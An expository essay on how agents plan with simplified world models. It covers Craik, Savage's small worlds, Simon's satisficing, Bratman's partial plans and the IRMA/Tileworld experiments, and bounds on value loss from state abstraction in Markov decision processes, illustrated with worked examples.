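# Coarse-Grained World Models and Planning in Accounts of Agency

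## Planning with a simplified model of the world

An agent is a system that chooses among actions based on their likely effects. People are the standard example. Animals, firms and robots are also candidates, though philosophers disagree about what a system must have to qualify. An agent's environment is everything outside it that affects the outcomes of its actions.

An agent plans by predicting what would follow from several possible courses of action and comparing the predictions to choose one. Its world model is whatever in it makes those predictions possible, such as a walker's memory of the streets or a set of equations in a computer. No agent has a model of its whole environment, because the environment contains far more detail than the agent could store, and even a small fraction of that detail would take too long to search. Agents therefore plan with coarse models, which treat many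 distinct situations as one or leave out some causes and effects. Work in psychology, economics, philosophy, computer science and physics bears on how such models arise, when they are good enough to act on, and how having one relates to being an agent.

### One decision, taken apart

A woman wants to catch a nine o'clock train. At half past eight she has two possible actions, taking the bus or walking. A state is a description of everything relevant to the problem, which here means the time, her position and whether traffic is light or heavy. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Suppose the bus reaches the station in time with probability 0.95 in light traffic and 0.40 in heavy traffic, while walking gets her there in time with probability 0.95 regardless of traffic.

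She also prefers some outcomes to others, and a utility is a number that measures how much she values an outcome. Suppose catching the train has a utility of 10 for her, catching it tired from the walk has 8, and missing it has 0. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Walking has an expected utility of 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 on any morning, while the bus has 9.5 in light traffic and 4 in heavy traffic.

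So her best policy is to take the bus when traffic is light and walk when it is heavy. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation (or for each history of situations). A plan is a course of action that an agent chooses in advance by comparing predicted consequences. It may be partial. For example, she can decide at breakfast to take the bus without deciding where to sit. A thermostat has a policy, since it switches the heating on below one temperature and off above another, but it has no plan because it does not compare predictions.

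### Three ways to simplify

Her model is already coarse, because "heavy traffic" covers an enormous number of arrangements of cars. A coarse-graining maps detailed states to the fewer states of a coarse model, and the simplest way to build one is to merge states into groups.

She could merge further and stop distinguishing light from heavy traffic. If six mornings in ten have light traffic, the bus is in time with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.73. Its expected utility falls to 7.3, below the 7.6 for walking, so she walks every day, which loses her some utility on the light mornings. The figure 0.73 also depends on how often traffic is light, so it becomes wrong if roadworks make heavy traffic more common, even though 0.95 and 0.40 remain correct.

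Another way to simplify is to omit a cause. Drivers sometimes strike, and she may leave strikes out of her model. Strikes then have no influence on her predictions, whereas if she had merged strike days with ordinary days, they would still pull down the average for the bus.

She can also lengthen the time steps. If her model uses one-minute steps with two possible actions at each, the half hour contains 2³⁰ courses of action, more than a billion. There are only two if the model treats "take the bus" as a single step lasting until arrival, but it then can't represent getting off a stuck bus and walking the rest of the way.

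The distinction between abstraction and idealization applies to all of these. Abstraction leaves out detail without misrepresenting what remains, while idealization simplifies by representing something as other than it is. She is abstracting if she leaves strikes out of her model and makes no claim about them, whereas assuming that the drivers never strike is an idealization. The difference can also depend on how she reads a number. The figure 0.73 is true as a long-run average over her mornings, but false as the chance of catching the train on this particular morning, when she can see the traffic. An abstraction gives her no false belief to correct, but it can still mislead her because the missing detail may be the one that matters.

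### Craik's model in the head

In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) asked what mechanism lets thought predict an event without making it happen. An engineer can find out whether a bridge will hold by building it and sending a train across, or by calculating. Craik divided the calculation into three steps: translating the external process into symbols, reasoning from these to other symbols, and translating those back into external events. Machines already carried out the same steps. Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys on levers that looked nothing like a tide, but it combined oscillations of different frequencies into one that closely matched the rise and fall of the water.

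By a model Craik meant a physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. It works in the same way as that process, in whatever respects are under consideration at the time. His hypothesis was that nervous systems contain such models. An organism that carried a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arose. The gain is one of cost. Shipbuilders tested the design of the *Queen Mary* on a model in a tank because a tank is cheaper than an ocean. (Predictive processing, the theory that brains predict their sensory input and correct their models by the errors, is a later relative of this idea.)

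Craik wrote that any working model is an analogy and breaks down somewhere, either because it lacks properties of the process or because it has properties that the process does not have. The missing properties correspond roughly to abstraction, and the extra ones to idealization. He also warned that a symbol or neural pattern is liable to mislead if it represents two distinct types of thing. An agent creates such a representation whenever it merges states. Craik gave no rule for when two things are different enough to need separate symbols, and he left open what determines the respects "under consideration".

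### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage came to the same difficulty from the theory of rational choice. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, revised from the 1954 edition) sets out to define consistent choice under uncertainty. It uses states of the world, consequences (anything that may happen to the person), and acts, which are functions that assign a consequence to each state. As Gaifman and Liu (2018) summarize the result in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, any preferences among acts that satisfy Savage's postulates determine a probability for each event and a utility for each consequence, such that the person prefers acts with higher expected utility. Savage thus derives the probabilities from the person's preferences instead of assuming them.

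Savage's example is an omelet. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and can break a sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The sixth egg is either good or rotten, so there are two states. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, Savage adds that question to the description of the world and gets four states. If a ruined omelet would force a further decision about breakfast, Savage rewrites the act as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". Rewriting acts this way turns any chain of decisions into a single choice of policy.

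The method has no built-in stopping point. Taken to its extreme, it requires each person to choose a policy for the rest of life, in every detail, considering every possible state of the universe. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought such complete planning was beyond human power even for a picnic or a game of chess. In practice, people consider only a small world, each state of which is a set of states of a larger world. For example, someone who cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen can use a small world with two states, good and rotten. Each corresponds to 2,048 of the 4,096 possible combinations of good and rotten eggs in the dozen. Savage distinguished this grouping of states from ignoring some states outright, which a person may do when she thinks them virtually impossible.

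Simplifying the model makes consequences coarse as well as states, so a sure consequence in the small world is an act with uncertain results in the larger world. In Savage's example, a man named Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and no car. "Owning the convertible" counts as a sure consequence in the small world, but in the larger world its value depends on whether Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, on sickness in the family and on inflation.

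When, then, does a decision in the small world agree with the decision in the more detailed one? Savage stipulated that preferences in the small world copy those in the large one, and asked whether probabilities and utilities carry over as well. Utilities do. If the small world satisfies his postulates, the expected utility of each coarse consequence in the large world will serve as its utility in the small one. Probabilities may not. Let *g* and *h* be two coarse consequences, of which the person prefers *h*, and let *P*(*B*) be the probability of an event *B* in the large world. The probability that fits the person's choices in the small world is

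$$Q(B) = \frac{E(h-g \mid B)\,P(B)}{E(h-g)}$$

where *E* stands for expected utility, and *E*(*h* − *g* | *B*) is the expected advantage of *h* over *g* if *B* happens. *Q* and *P* agree for every event only if that advantage is on average the same whichever event happens.

An example with invented numbers shows how the small world and the detailed world can value the same choice differently. Suppose Jones has an even chance of getting his holiday, and a convertible is worth 3 more to him than no car if he gets it and 1 more if he does not, an average of 2. He can choose between a ticket that wins the convertible if he gets his holiday and one that wins it if he does not. In the detailed world, the holiday ticket is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5 and the other ½ × 1 = 0.5. If Jones plans in the small world, with a convertible worth 2 and even odds, both tickets are worth 1 and he is indifferent. An observer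 who knows only the small world and sees him take the holiday ticket will conclude that Jones puts the chance of a holiday at 0.75. Two states are too few to satisfy all of Savage's postulates, but Savage gave a mathematical example with infinitely many states that satisfies them and fails in the same way.

Savage called a small world that satisfies the postulates a pseudo-microcosm. If its probabilities also agree with those of the large world, he called it a microcosm. Nobody can check for this agreement without consulting the large world, which the small world was meant to make unnecessary. Savage saw two partial solutions. The first applies when the events plainly have no bearing on the value of the prizes, as when somebody draws numbered tickets from a drum. The second is that agreement follows if the small world satisfies the postulates and contains two consequences of different value,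 each worth the same in every state of the large world.

Constants of that kind are hard to find. Gaifman and Liu give the example of a traveller for whom "arrived by plane" is a possible consequence in one state but impossible in the state where the airline has cancelled the flight. Savage called a consequence "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated". He felt that the danger of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a microcosm was remote, but he offered little argument for this and admitted that the lack of a usable test was a reason for caution. He also could not state criteria for choosing a small world. He suspected that the choice rests on judgment and experience and that no sharp general principle exists.

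The phrase "small world" has since acquired a looser sense. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses it for a world in which an agent can always work out where its choices could lead before acting. Chess is small in Savage's technical sense, because it has far fewer states than the universe, but not in the looser sense, because nobody can look all the way ahead.

### Simon's limited chooser

Savage's theory ignores the effort of thinking. Gaifman and Liu point out that his ideal person has unlimited deductive powers and knows the answer to every decidable mathematical question. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed replacing the "economic man" of standard theory, who knows his options and can calculate the best one, with a chooser with the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. This approach is now called bounded rationality, which means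 choosing well given limited time, memory, information and computing power. Simon wrote that a theory should take into account, among other things, the simplifications that a chooser deliberately makes in its model of the situation to bring the model within its computing capacity.

Simon began by coarsening the values assigned to outcomes. Someone selling a house, for example, may count any price above 15,000 dollars as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. That makes much of the predictive detail unnecessary. The chooser starts with a very rough idea of which outcomes each action could lead to and picks out some that would be satisfactory. She then gathers information only about the actions that might lead there, and stops when she finds one whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions in chess. Sixteen moves, eight by each player,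 allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, and he roughly estimated that the procedure left fewer than 100 to examine.

Simon's account goes further than Craik's or Savage's because it lets the level of detail depend on the purpose and change during the search. But the choice now depends heavily on where the chooser draws the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Simon suggested that this "aspiration level" rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, though he called the principle vague. He showed that a house seller could calculate the best price to hold out for by working backward from the last possible day of sale, but the calculation requires the probabilities of all later offers. A seller who lacks them starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. Simon had no theory of the order in which people examine their options, and he gave no bound on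 how far a simplified model may depart from reality before its user chooses badly.

In 1956 Simon shifted his focus from the decision-maker to its environment. He modeled an organism searching for food and used the word "satisfice" for settling on an option that is good enough. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose reimplementation, illustrates the importance of vision and fairly direct movement where food is rare. An agent's environment thus partly determines how simple its method of choosing can be.

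We can ask four questions about any account of agents that plan with coarse models. First, what is missing from the model, and did the agent merge it, omit it or skip over it in time? Second, is the level of detail set by the task, the computation required, the structure of the environment or the person describing the system? Third, what counts as an agent, and does a system need a world model to be one? Fourth, is the agent limited by time, memory, knowledge, energy or its own place inside the world it is trying to predict?

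## Bratman's account of agents with partial plans

Savage's ideal decision-maker settles everything in one choice of policy, and Simon's chooser stops at the first option that is good enough. Both theories focus on the moment of choice. The philosopher Michael Bratman was more interested in the time between deciding and acting. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that people with limited time decide some matters in advance, leave others open, and treat those decisions as fixed while they work out the rest. Because it leaves some matters open, the plan is coarse, as is the world model behind it.

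### Intentions and desires

Some philosophers explained intention entirely through belief and desire. On their view, a man raises his arm intentionally to hail a cab when his desire for a cab and his belief that raising his arm will get him one cause him to raise it. His intention to fly home on Sunday would also be some combination of beliefs and desires. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman argued that this approach is mistaken because "we are planning creatures". He began with intentions about the future and asked what people use them for.

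In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gave two reasons for planning ahead instead of making each decision at the last moment. First, deliberation takes time, so someone who always waits will often have to act without thinking. Second, people need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. For example, Bratman's spouse can plan to meet his flight only if he has already chosen one.

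Even a strong desire can't play the role of an intention. Someone may want to spend Sunday evening in each of two cities, but she can't rationally intend to spend it in both. When the time for action comes, an intention normally controls what she does, whereas a desire competes with her other desires. Once she has formed an intention, she also normally doesn't reconsider it unless her relevant beliefs or desires change. Bratman treated this resistance to reconsideration as a defining feature of intention.

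Bratman assumed that practical rationality is ultimately about satisfying rational desires, and he did not think that intending to do something adds a basic reason for doing it. Intentions instead supply "framework reasons", which help determine the options a person should consider. The force of these reasons comes from how well the whole practice of planning serves her desires. Some critics reply that intentions are still only complexes of beliefs and desires. Cariani argues in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that this hardly matters to someone designing a machine, who has good reason to separate intentions from other desires if the two play different roles in the machine.

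Bratman's theory describes "planning agents like us", who have limited resources and a strong need to coordinate. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) allows that an agent with unlimited computing power could perhaps calculate the best available action anew at each moment. Such an agent would have purposes and act on them, as would an animal that acts on its present wants and beliefs without deciding anything in advance. Planning agents are therefore one kind of purposive agent. They have a world model, as other purposive agents may, but they also commit to actions in advance and let those commitments guide their later thinking.

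### How a partial plan works

A plan may be partial in time, covering some hours of the day and not others, or partial in structure, when the agent has chosen an end but not the means. Bratman and colleagues describe someone who has decided to pick up a book at the bookstore but has not chosen a route or a credit card. Her plan forms a hierarchy, since paying by card would be a means to buying the book, which is a means to reading it. She can fill in the lower levels later without reconsidering the upper ones. Earlier planning programs such as NOAH also worked from the top down, but they used incomplete plans only as steps toward building a complete one. Bratman and colleagues proposed that an agent start acting while its plan is still incomplete.

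A partial plan is a coarse description of the agent's future actions. "Buy the book" covers every combination of route and payment that ends with the agent owning it, much as "heavy traffic" covers many arrangements of cars. She leaves out the details partly to save effort and partly because she doesn't know enough to choose them well. A detailed plan for the distant future could be a waste of time, because the world may change in ways she can't anticipate.

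An agent's plans should be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, which means roughly that she should be able to carry them all out if her beliefs are true. Whether two plans conflict can depend on how detailed they are. If she plans to spend all her cash at lunch, she can't consistently plan to buy a book with cash too, but she can plan to buy the book without settling how to pay, because she may still use a card.

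Her plans should also have means-end coherence. This requires her to fill in steps over time, so that her plans are always at least as detailed as she believes they must be by then for her to succeed. The minimum level of detail therefore rises as the time for action approaches. At breakfast she can leave the route to the bookstore open, but once she is at the front door she needs to know which way to turn.

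Bratman uses the example of a flight home to show how existing plans narrow later choices. He intends to fly on Sunday evening, so he has to get from his hotel to the airport, and only options that help with this are relevant. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he excludes it without weighing its merits because he also plans to meet an old friend then. That leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting, which he compares for speed, convenience and cost.

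An agent can also assume in her reasoning that she will do what she intends. Her intentions then simplify her world model, because she no longer has to predict what would happen if she did something else. If a weekend involves ten independent yes-or-no decisions, there are 1,024 combinations to consider, but only 64 once she has settled four of them.

An agent who chooses an end before the means may choose a worse end, even if the plan is consistent and coherent. Bratman picks a Sunday flight before arranging the trip to the airport, but the flight's value depends partly on that trip. If the only way to get there turns out to be an expensive cab, a Saturday flight might have been better, though his plan is consistent and he can fill it in on time.

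### The 1988 architecture

Bratman worked with the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack to turn this account into a design for an artificial agent, later known as IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture). Planning programs had typically assumed that the world would stand still while they planned. The new design was for an agent whose situation may change while it is still thinking. It stores beliefs, desires, a library of recipes for achieving various effects, and the plans that the agent has actually adopted. Its reasoning runs as follows:

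1. The means-end reasoner takes a partial plan and proposes ways to fill it in. For a plan to read a certain book, it might propose going to the library or to the bookstore. It can run at any time, but it must run when the plan is in danger of becoming incoherent.
2. The opportunity analyzer proposes options when the agent perceives a change in its environment. These options need not serve any existing plan.
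3. The compatibility filter checks each option against the agent's plans and passes the compatible ones on to deliberation.
4. The filter override works in parallel and looks for problems or opportunities important enough to justify reopening a plan. If an incompatible option meets one of its conditions, deliberation compares that option with the intention it conflicts with. The agent ignores all other incompatible options.
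5. Deliberation weighs the competing options and produces new intentions, which the agent adds to its plans.

The filter is useful only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggested, for example, that it could check only whether two activities overlap in space and time, which a computer can often do efficiently. They accepted that a fast filter may be "leaky" and pass some options that conflict with the agent's plans, or "clogged" and block some that do not.

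The override has to balance two kinds of error. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an incompatible option leads it to reconsider, and bold when it does not. They illustrate the difference with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie goes to fix a faulty video display and brings a new picture tube, because tubes often burn out.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does it pay? |
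|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders at length and repairs it | No, the small gain does not cover the time spent |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it as planned | No, the plan stays the same |
| There is a spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on with the plan | Yes |
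| There is a spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | Carries on with the plan | No |
| There is a spare tube, slightly better, but comparing them would displace important work | Carries on with the plan | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie installs the inferior tube, though she would have chosen the better one if she had deliberated. Bratman and colleagues do not regard this as a fault in the design, because deliberating would have used more resources than the better tube justified.

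No override can trigger deliberation only when it would lead to a worthwhile change. If one could, the agent could skip the deliberation and switch plans whenever the override was triggered. A designer can make needless deliberation rarer only by making missed worthwhile changes more common, and vice versa. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should be quick to reconsider replacing one. If the available tubes are nearly identical, Rosie should usually stick with the one it brought.

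### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) presented a simulated environment for testing such strategies. The Tileworld is a grid on which a single agent pushes tiles into holes and steers around obstacles. Each hole has a score, which the agent earns by filling it. Objects appear and disappear while the agent is thinking and moving, at a rate the experimenter sets.

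The agent ran on a version of the 1988 architecture. Its override triggered reconsideration if a new hole's score exceeded that of the current target by more than a threshold *v*, so a low threshold made the agent cautious and a high one made it bold. Deliberation could use a fuller estimate, which Cariani gives as

$$LV(h)=\frac{\text{score}(h)}{\text{dist}(a,h)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}2\,\text{dist}(h,t_i)}$$

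Here *LV*(*h*) is the "likely value" of hole *h*, dist(*a*, *h*) is the agent's distance from it, and *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the *n* tiles needed to fill it.

The quick test and the fuller estimate can disagree. In an invented example, the agent is heading for an 8-point hole five steps away, and the one tile it needs is two steps from the hole. The hole's likely value is 8/(5 + 4), or about 0.89. A 12-point hole then appears ten steps away, with its tile five steps from it, and has a likely value of 12/(10 + 10) = 0.6. If *v* is 3, the 4-point difference triggers the override, and the agent spends time deliberating and then keeps its plan. If instead another 8-point hole appears one step away with a tile right beside it, its likely value is 8/(1 + 2), or about 2.67, but the agent ignores it because the two scores are equal.

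In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld and replaced the override with a timer. Their cautious agent reconsidered at every tick, their bold agent only after completing its current intention, and a third type after a fixed number of ticks. According to Cariani's summary, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they did not waste time reconsidering, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

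Pollack later ran a larger test with the original kind of filter in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. The first Tileworld had given agents little to deliberate about, since their only top-level goal was to fill holes and a hole earned the same score however they filled it. She added a need for fuel, a goal of building stockpiles of tiles, and extra points for using tiles that matched a hole's shape. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its current plan, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it perceived.

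The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at all 11 rates of change. The difference was not enormous, but it was statistically significant at every rate except the slowest and the fastest. Scores varied widely in the slowest world because agents could sometimes complete every task, while both agents failed at nearly every task in the fastest.

Commitment helped most at intermediate rates of change. Pollack attributed this to two effects of a faster-changing world. Extra reasoning does more harm because there are more options to consider and less time to act on them. But missing a good opportunity also does more harm, because the agent can complete only a small share of its tasks and needs to succeed at each one it attempts. Beyond a certain point, more commitment brought no further improvement.

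She presented her results as replicating and extending those of Kinny and Georgeff, but the two sets of results appear to conflict for very fast worlds, where Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents did best and hers had no advantage. This may be because their bold agent could not reconsider until it had finished its plan, whereas hers occasionally could. Her richer environment may also have made deliberation more demanding. The advantage of commitment depends on how demanding deliberation is, and Pollack and Ringuette noted that a separate filter may be redundant where deliberation is extremely simple.

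The Tileworld rules are not a general theory of when to reconsider. Cariani points out that comparing scores no longer works if the agent aims to reach a certain total as early as possible, and that a timer goes off regardless of what has changed. A general rule could compare how desirable the options are overall, but deliberation already does that, so the filter would save almost no effort. Cariani instead proposes that an agent reconsider when an option incompatible with its plan is valuable enough in some single respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort.

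### Is it irrational to keep a plan one would now reject?

Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report. An intention expresses a judgment based on what a person currently believes, and if those beliefs turn out to be wrong, she generally has no reason to act on it. If Davidson is right, it seems irrational for her to stick to a plan that she would drop if she reconsidered it.

Bratman replied that reconsidering a plan takes time and effort. In one of his examples, someone has chosen the theater over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected. Suppose she would prefer the concert if she thought it over. To find this out, she would have to work out how to get there and whether switching would upset other plans she has built around the theater. If the time and effort outweigh what she would gain by switching, she does better to buy the ticket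 and go in.

How can someone tell that reconsidering a plan isn't worthwhile without doing some of it? Bratman answered that people usually don't deliberate about whether to deliberate. They rely on habits of noticing some changes and passing over others. He judged these habits by how well they could be expected to satisfy a person's rational desires over the long term. That includes the benefits of being reliable, since others are more willing to make plans with someone who keeps to them. (In game-like experiments, Cheng (2025) found that people stuck more firmly to one of two equally desirable goals in social settings, even when the only other person present was a passive observer.) If a habit is reasonable, it is also reasonable to keep an intention because of it, even when reconsidering would have turned out better.

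The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had raised a problem for moral theories with the same structure. Rule utilitarians judge rules by their consequences and individual acts by whether they follow the rules. Suppose someone made a promise to a dying person on a desert island, and breaking it would now have the best consequences. If she accepts the rule of keeping promises only because of its consequences, why should she follow it here? Smart called following it in such cases "superstitious rule-worship". An agent who values a habit for its results looks equally irrational if she follows it when she can see the results will be worse.

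Bratman avoided this problem by limiting the cases in which an agent may rely on habit. If it is obvious to her that changing her plan would be worth the trouble, she is obliged to reconsider unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgment. He therefore agreed with the objection about someone who sees that she should switch and carries on regardless. He was defending the person who has not checked, because checking takes time and effort and her habit of not checking serves her well overall.

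Edward McClennen challenged this restriction with a version of Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers a man a million dollars if, at midnight, he intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make him sick but not kill him. A machine tests whether he has the intention and is capable of carrying it out, and he learns the result in the morning. By the afternoon he either has the money or does not, so he no longer has a reason to drink. Since he can foresee this at midnight, he fails the test. McClennen recommended being a "resolute chooser", who would stick to the intention and drink, because someone with that policy gets the money. He thought Bratman should agree, because Bratman had already accepted that a person benefits from coordinating with his future selves. Bratman disagreed, because in the afternoon the man would clearly see that he was better off not drinking.

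This answer costs Bratman's agent a million dollars, although Bratman judges habits by how well they satisfy desires over the long run. He admitted that habits without an exception for obvious cases might sometimes do better. He kept the exception because a reflective agent seeks to justify each act as well as the habit behind it, and the man could not justify drinking when the afternoon came. Someone designing a machine does not face this difficulty, because she can build in whichever strategy for reconsidering plans works best over the long run. Bratman therefore conjectured that a policy without the exception may be appropriate for artificial planners, even though he rejected it for reflective agents like us.

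## What a coarse model costs and what it saves

Savage and Simon left open how far an agent can simplify its model before it chooses badly. For a large class of planning problems, computer scientists have since proved bounds on how much an agent can lose by simplifying. Other researchers have used information theory to work out which distinctions an agent should ignore when drawing each one takes resources.

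### A courier with two routes

A courier has to get a parcel across a river. The bridge takes 10 minutes if it is open and 40 if it is closed, because he then has to turn back and drive around. The ring road always takes 20. The bridge is open with probability 0.9 on dry days and 0.3 on wet days, and dry and wet days are equally common. He can see the weather when he sets out, but he learns whether the bridge is open only when he reaches it. His expected times in minutes are:

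| | Bridge | Ring road |
|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 13 | 20 |
| Wet day | 31 | 20 |
| Weather merged | 22 | 20 |

If his world model includes the weather, he takes the bridge on dry days and the ring road on wet ones, and his trips average 16.5 minutes. If he merges the two kinds of day, his model gives the bridge a 0.6 probability of being open. The bridge then looks slower than the ring road, so he takes the ring road every day and averages 20 minutes. Merging adds 3.5 minutes to his average trip because he takes 7 minutes longer on dry days and the same time on wet ones.

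The model that includes weather is also coarse. A courier who heard on the radio whether the bridge was open would average 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 minutes. Modelling the weather therefore saves 3.5 of the 6 minutes that knowing whether the bridge was open would save.

His model also omits the colour of the cars he passes, but this doesn't make his choice of route any worse, because colour affects neither route. *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* similarly points out that nobody walking from the bedroom to the kitchen needs to think about where the car is.

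A planner can sometimes ignore a detail that affects the outcome without making a worse choice. If the ring road took 12 minutes, it would be faster than the bridge in any weather. The courier could then merge dry and wet days and still pick the best route, even though the bridge would be much slower in the rain. Merging them would hurt him only if knowing the weather would have changed his choice.

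A coarse model saves computation. Standard planning methods go through every state, and the number of states multiplies with each new variable. If the courier also recorded whether each of twenty parked cars was red, his two weather states would become 2²¹, or about two million. *Proximity-Based Non-uniform Abstractions for Approximate Planning* (Baum, Nicholson and Dix, 2012) describes a robot on a grid of 100 squares with three doors, each open or closed, and a record of whether the robot has damaged itself. That makes 1,600 states. Adding three keys, each of which the robot may or may not be carrying, raises the number to 12,800.

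Merging also pools experience. A courier who remembers twenty bridge crossings has twenty observations for a model that ignores weather, but perhaps only ten for each kind of weather if he models them separately. When he has little data, the coarse model may be more accurate.

### When merging loses nothing

Most of the theory concerns Markov decision processes. These consist of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes rewards count for less the later they come. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

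To build a coarse version, a planner puts states into groups and gives each group a weighted average of its members' rewards and transition probabilities. The courier's 22 minutes is one such average (½ × 13 + ½ × 31). The planner then finds the best policy for the coarse problem and follows it in the detailed one, taking the same action in every state of a group.

Grouping states loses nothing if, for every action, any two states in a group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of leading to each group. Days with red cars and days with blue cars meet this condition, unlike dry and wet days. Computer scientists call such a grouping a bisimulation, and *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) describes it as one that keeps the coarse problem Markov.

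A less demanding condition is also enough. Let *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) be the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally from then on. A planner can merge states that have the same *Q*\* for every action without losing any value, even if the merged model predicts the next state wrongly. Suppose that at either of two street corners, the courier will reach his customer in 8 minutes if he turns left and 11 if he turns right, but the corners lead into different streets. If he merges them, he will be wrong about which street comes next but will still correctly turn left.

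Exact merging, which combines states with identical values, can make a problem much smaller. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, use a grid called Upworld, where the agent can move left, right or up and earns a reward only at the top. All squares in a row have the same *Q*\* values, so a grid 10 rows high and 4 columns wide reduces from 40 states to 10. With a million columns, it would still reduce to 10. But such symmetry is rare. When Abel and colleagues generated a random problem with 100 states, no two had identical values, so exact merging removed none.

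### Bounds on the loss from approximate merging

Abel and colleagues therefore relaxed "the same" to "within ε". If all states in a group have *Q*\* values within ε of one another for every action, then the value lost by following the coarse policy, from any starting state, satisfies

$$V^{*}(s)-V^{\text{coarse}}(s)\;\le\;\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Averaging over a group introduces an error of at most ε at each time step, and these errors add up to at most ε/(1 − γ) over all future steps. The agent may overestimate the action it picks by that much and underestimate the best action by the same amount, so it can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in a single choice. It may make such a mistake at every later step too, so the total discounted loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

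The theorem assumes finitely many states, rewards between 0 and 1, and a planner that solves the coarse problem perfectly. The weights within a group can be anything that adds up to one.

Each of the courier's trips is a single decision, so γ is 0. The travel time for a given route differs between dry and wet days by at most 31 − 13 = 18 minutes, so ε = 18 and the bound is 36 minutes. (Measuring in minutes instead of on a scale from 0 to 1 only rescales the bound.) His true loss is 7 minutes on a dry day and none on a wet one. The bound is correct but useless, because the worse route is never more than 11 minutes slower than the better one on either kind of day.

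An agent usually doesn't know its *Q*\* values before it has solved the problem, so Abel and colleagues also proved a bound for merging states whose rewards and transition probabilities are within ε. The agent can check these without solving anything. The bound is much weaker:

$$V^{*}(s)-V^{\text{coarse}}(s)\;\le\;\frac{2\varepsilon\,\bigl(1+\gamma(|S|-1)\bigr)}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

Here |*S*| is the number of detailed states. With γ = 0.95, the value Abel and colleagues used in their experiments, no policy can have a total reward above 1/(1 − γ) = 20, so a bound of 20 or more is uninformative. The first bound is informative only if ε is below 0.025, and the second, for a problem with 100 states, only if ε is below about 0.000013. With ε that small, hardly any states in a realistic problem would qualify for merging.

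In practice, the loss of value can be smaller than these guarantees allow. Abel and colleagues merged states with similar *Q*\* values in five small problems. In NChain, where the agent can advance along a chain of ten states toward a large reward or go back for a small one, merging cut the number of states without any loss. In Minefield, a grid with hidden penalties, the loss was very small. In the random problem, the number of states fell smoothly as ε grew, and value fell correspondingly.

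The results were different in Taxi, where the agent has to deliver a passenger. Between ε = 0.02 and 0.025, merging reduced the number of states without hurting performance, but further merging made performance drop suddenly. Abel and colleagues attribute the drop to the problem's single goal: once the coarse model has lost some critical distinction, the agent can't deliver the passenger and gets no reward. In the random problem, many policies are nearly optimal, so an agent that loses the best one still has good ones left. How much a given amount of coarsening hurts performance therefore depends heavily on how many good policies the environment allows.

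### When the present state is no longer enough

A coarse model can also fail because merging destroys the Markov property. Suppose the courier makes a second trip in the afternoon, the weather lasts all day, and the bridge opens or closes independently on each trip, with the probabilities for that weather. In the merged model, the bridge is open with probability 0.6 on each trip, whatever happened earlier. But if he found it open in the morning, the day is probably dry, so the chance that it is open again is 0.75. The expected time by the bridge falls to 17.5 minutes, and he should take it. If he found it closed, the chance is only 0.375 and the expected time is 28.75 minutes.

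The morning's result is useful to a courier whose model leaves out the weather, though it would tell him nothing new if the model included it. Merging states has removed some of the information he needs from the present state. He can recover part of it by remembering what happened, but that makes the model larger again.

Baum and colleagues ran into a worse version of this with their robot. They wanted to ignore a door while the robot was far away and take it into account within, say, two steps of it. A planner that ignores a door has to represent it by a probability of being open. The door's actual state is fixed, so a robot that finds it closed will find it closed again if it retreats and comes back. But a planner that treats the door as random on each approach could recommend doing exactly that. Retrying does make sense for truly random outcomes, such as the robot's attempts to open a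 door, which succeed one time in ten. Baum and colleagues had to modify the planning algorithm to distinguish random outcomes from fixed states it had ignored.

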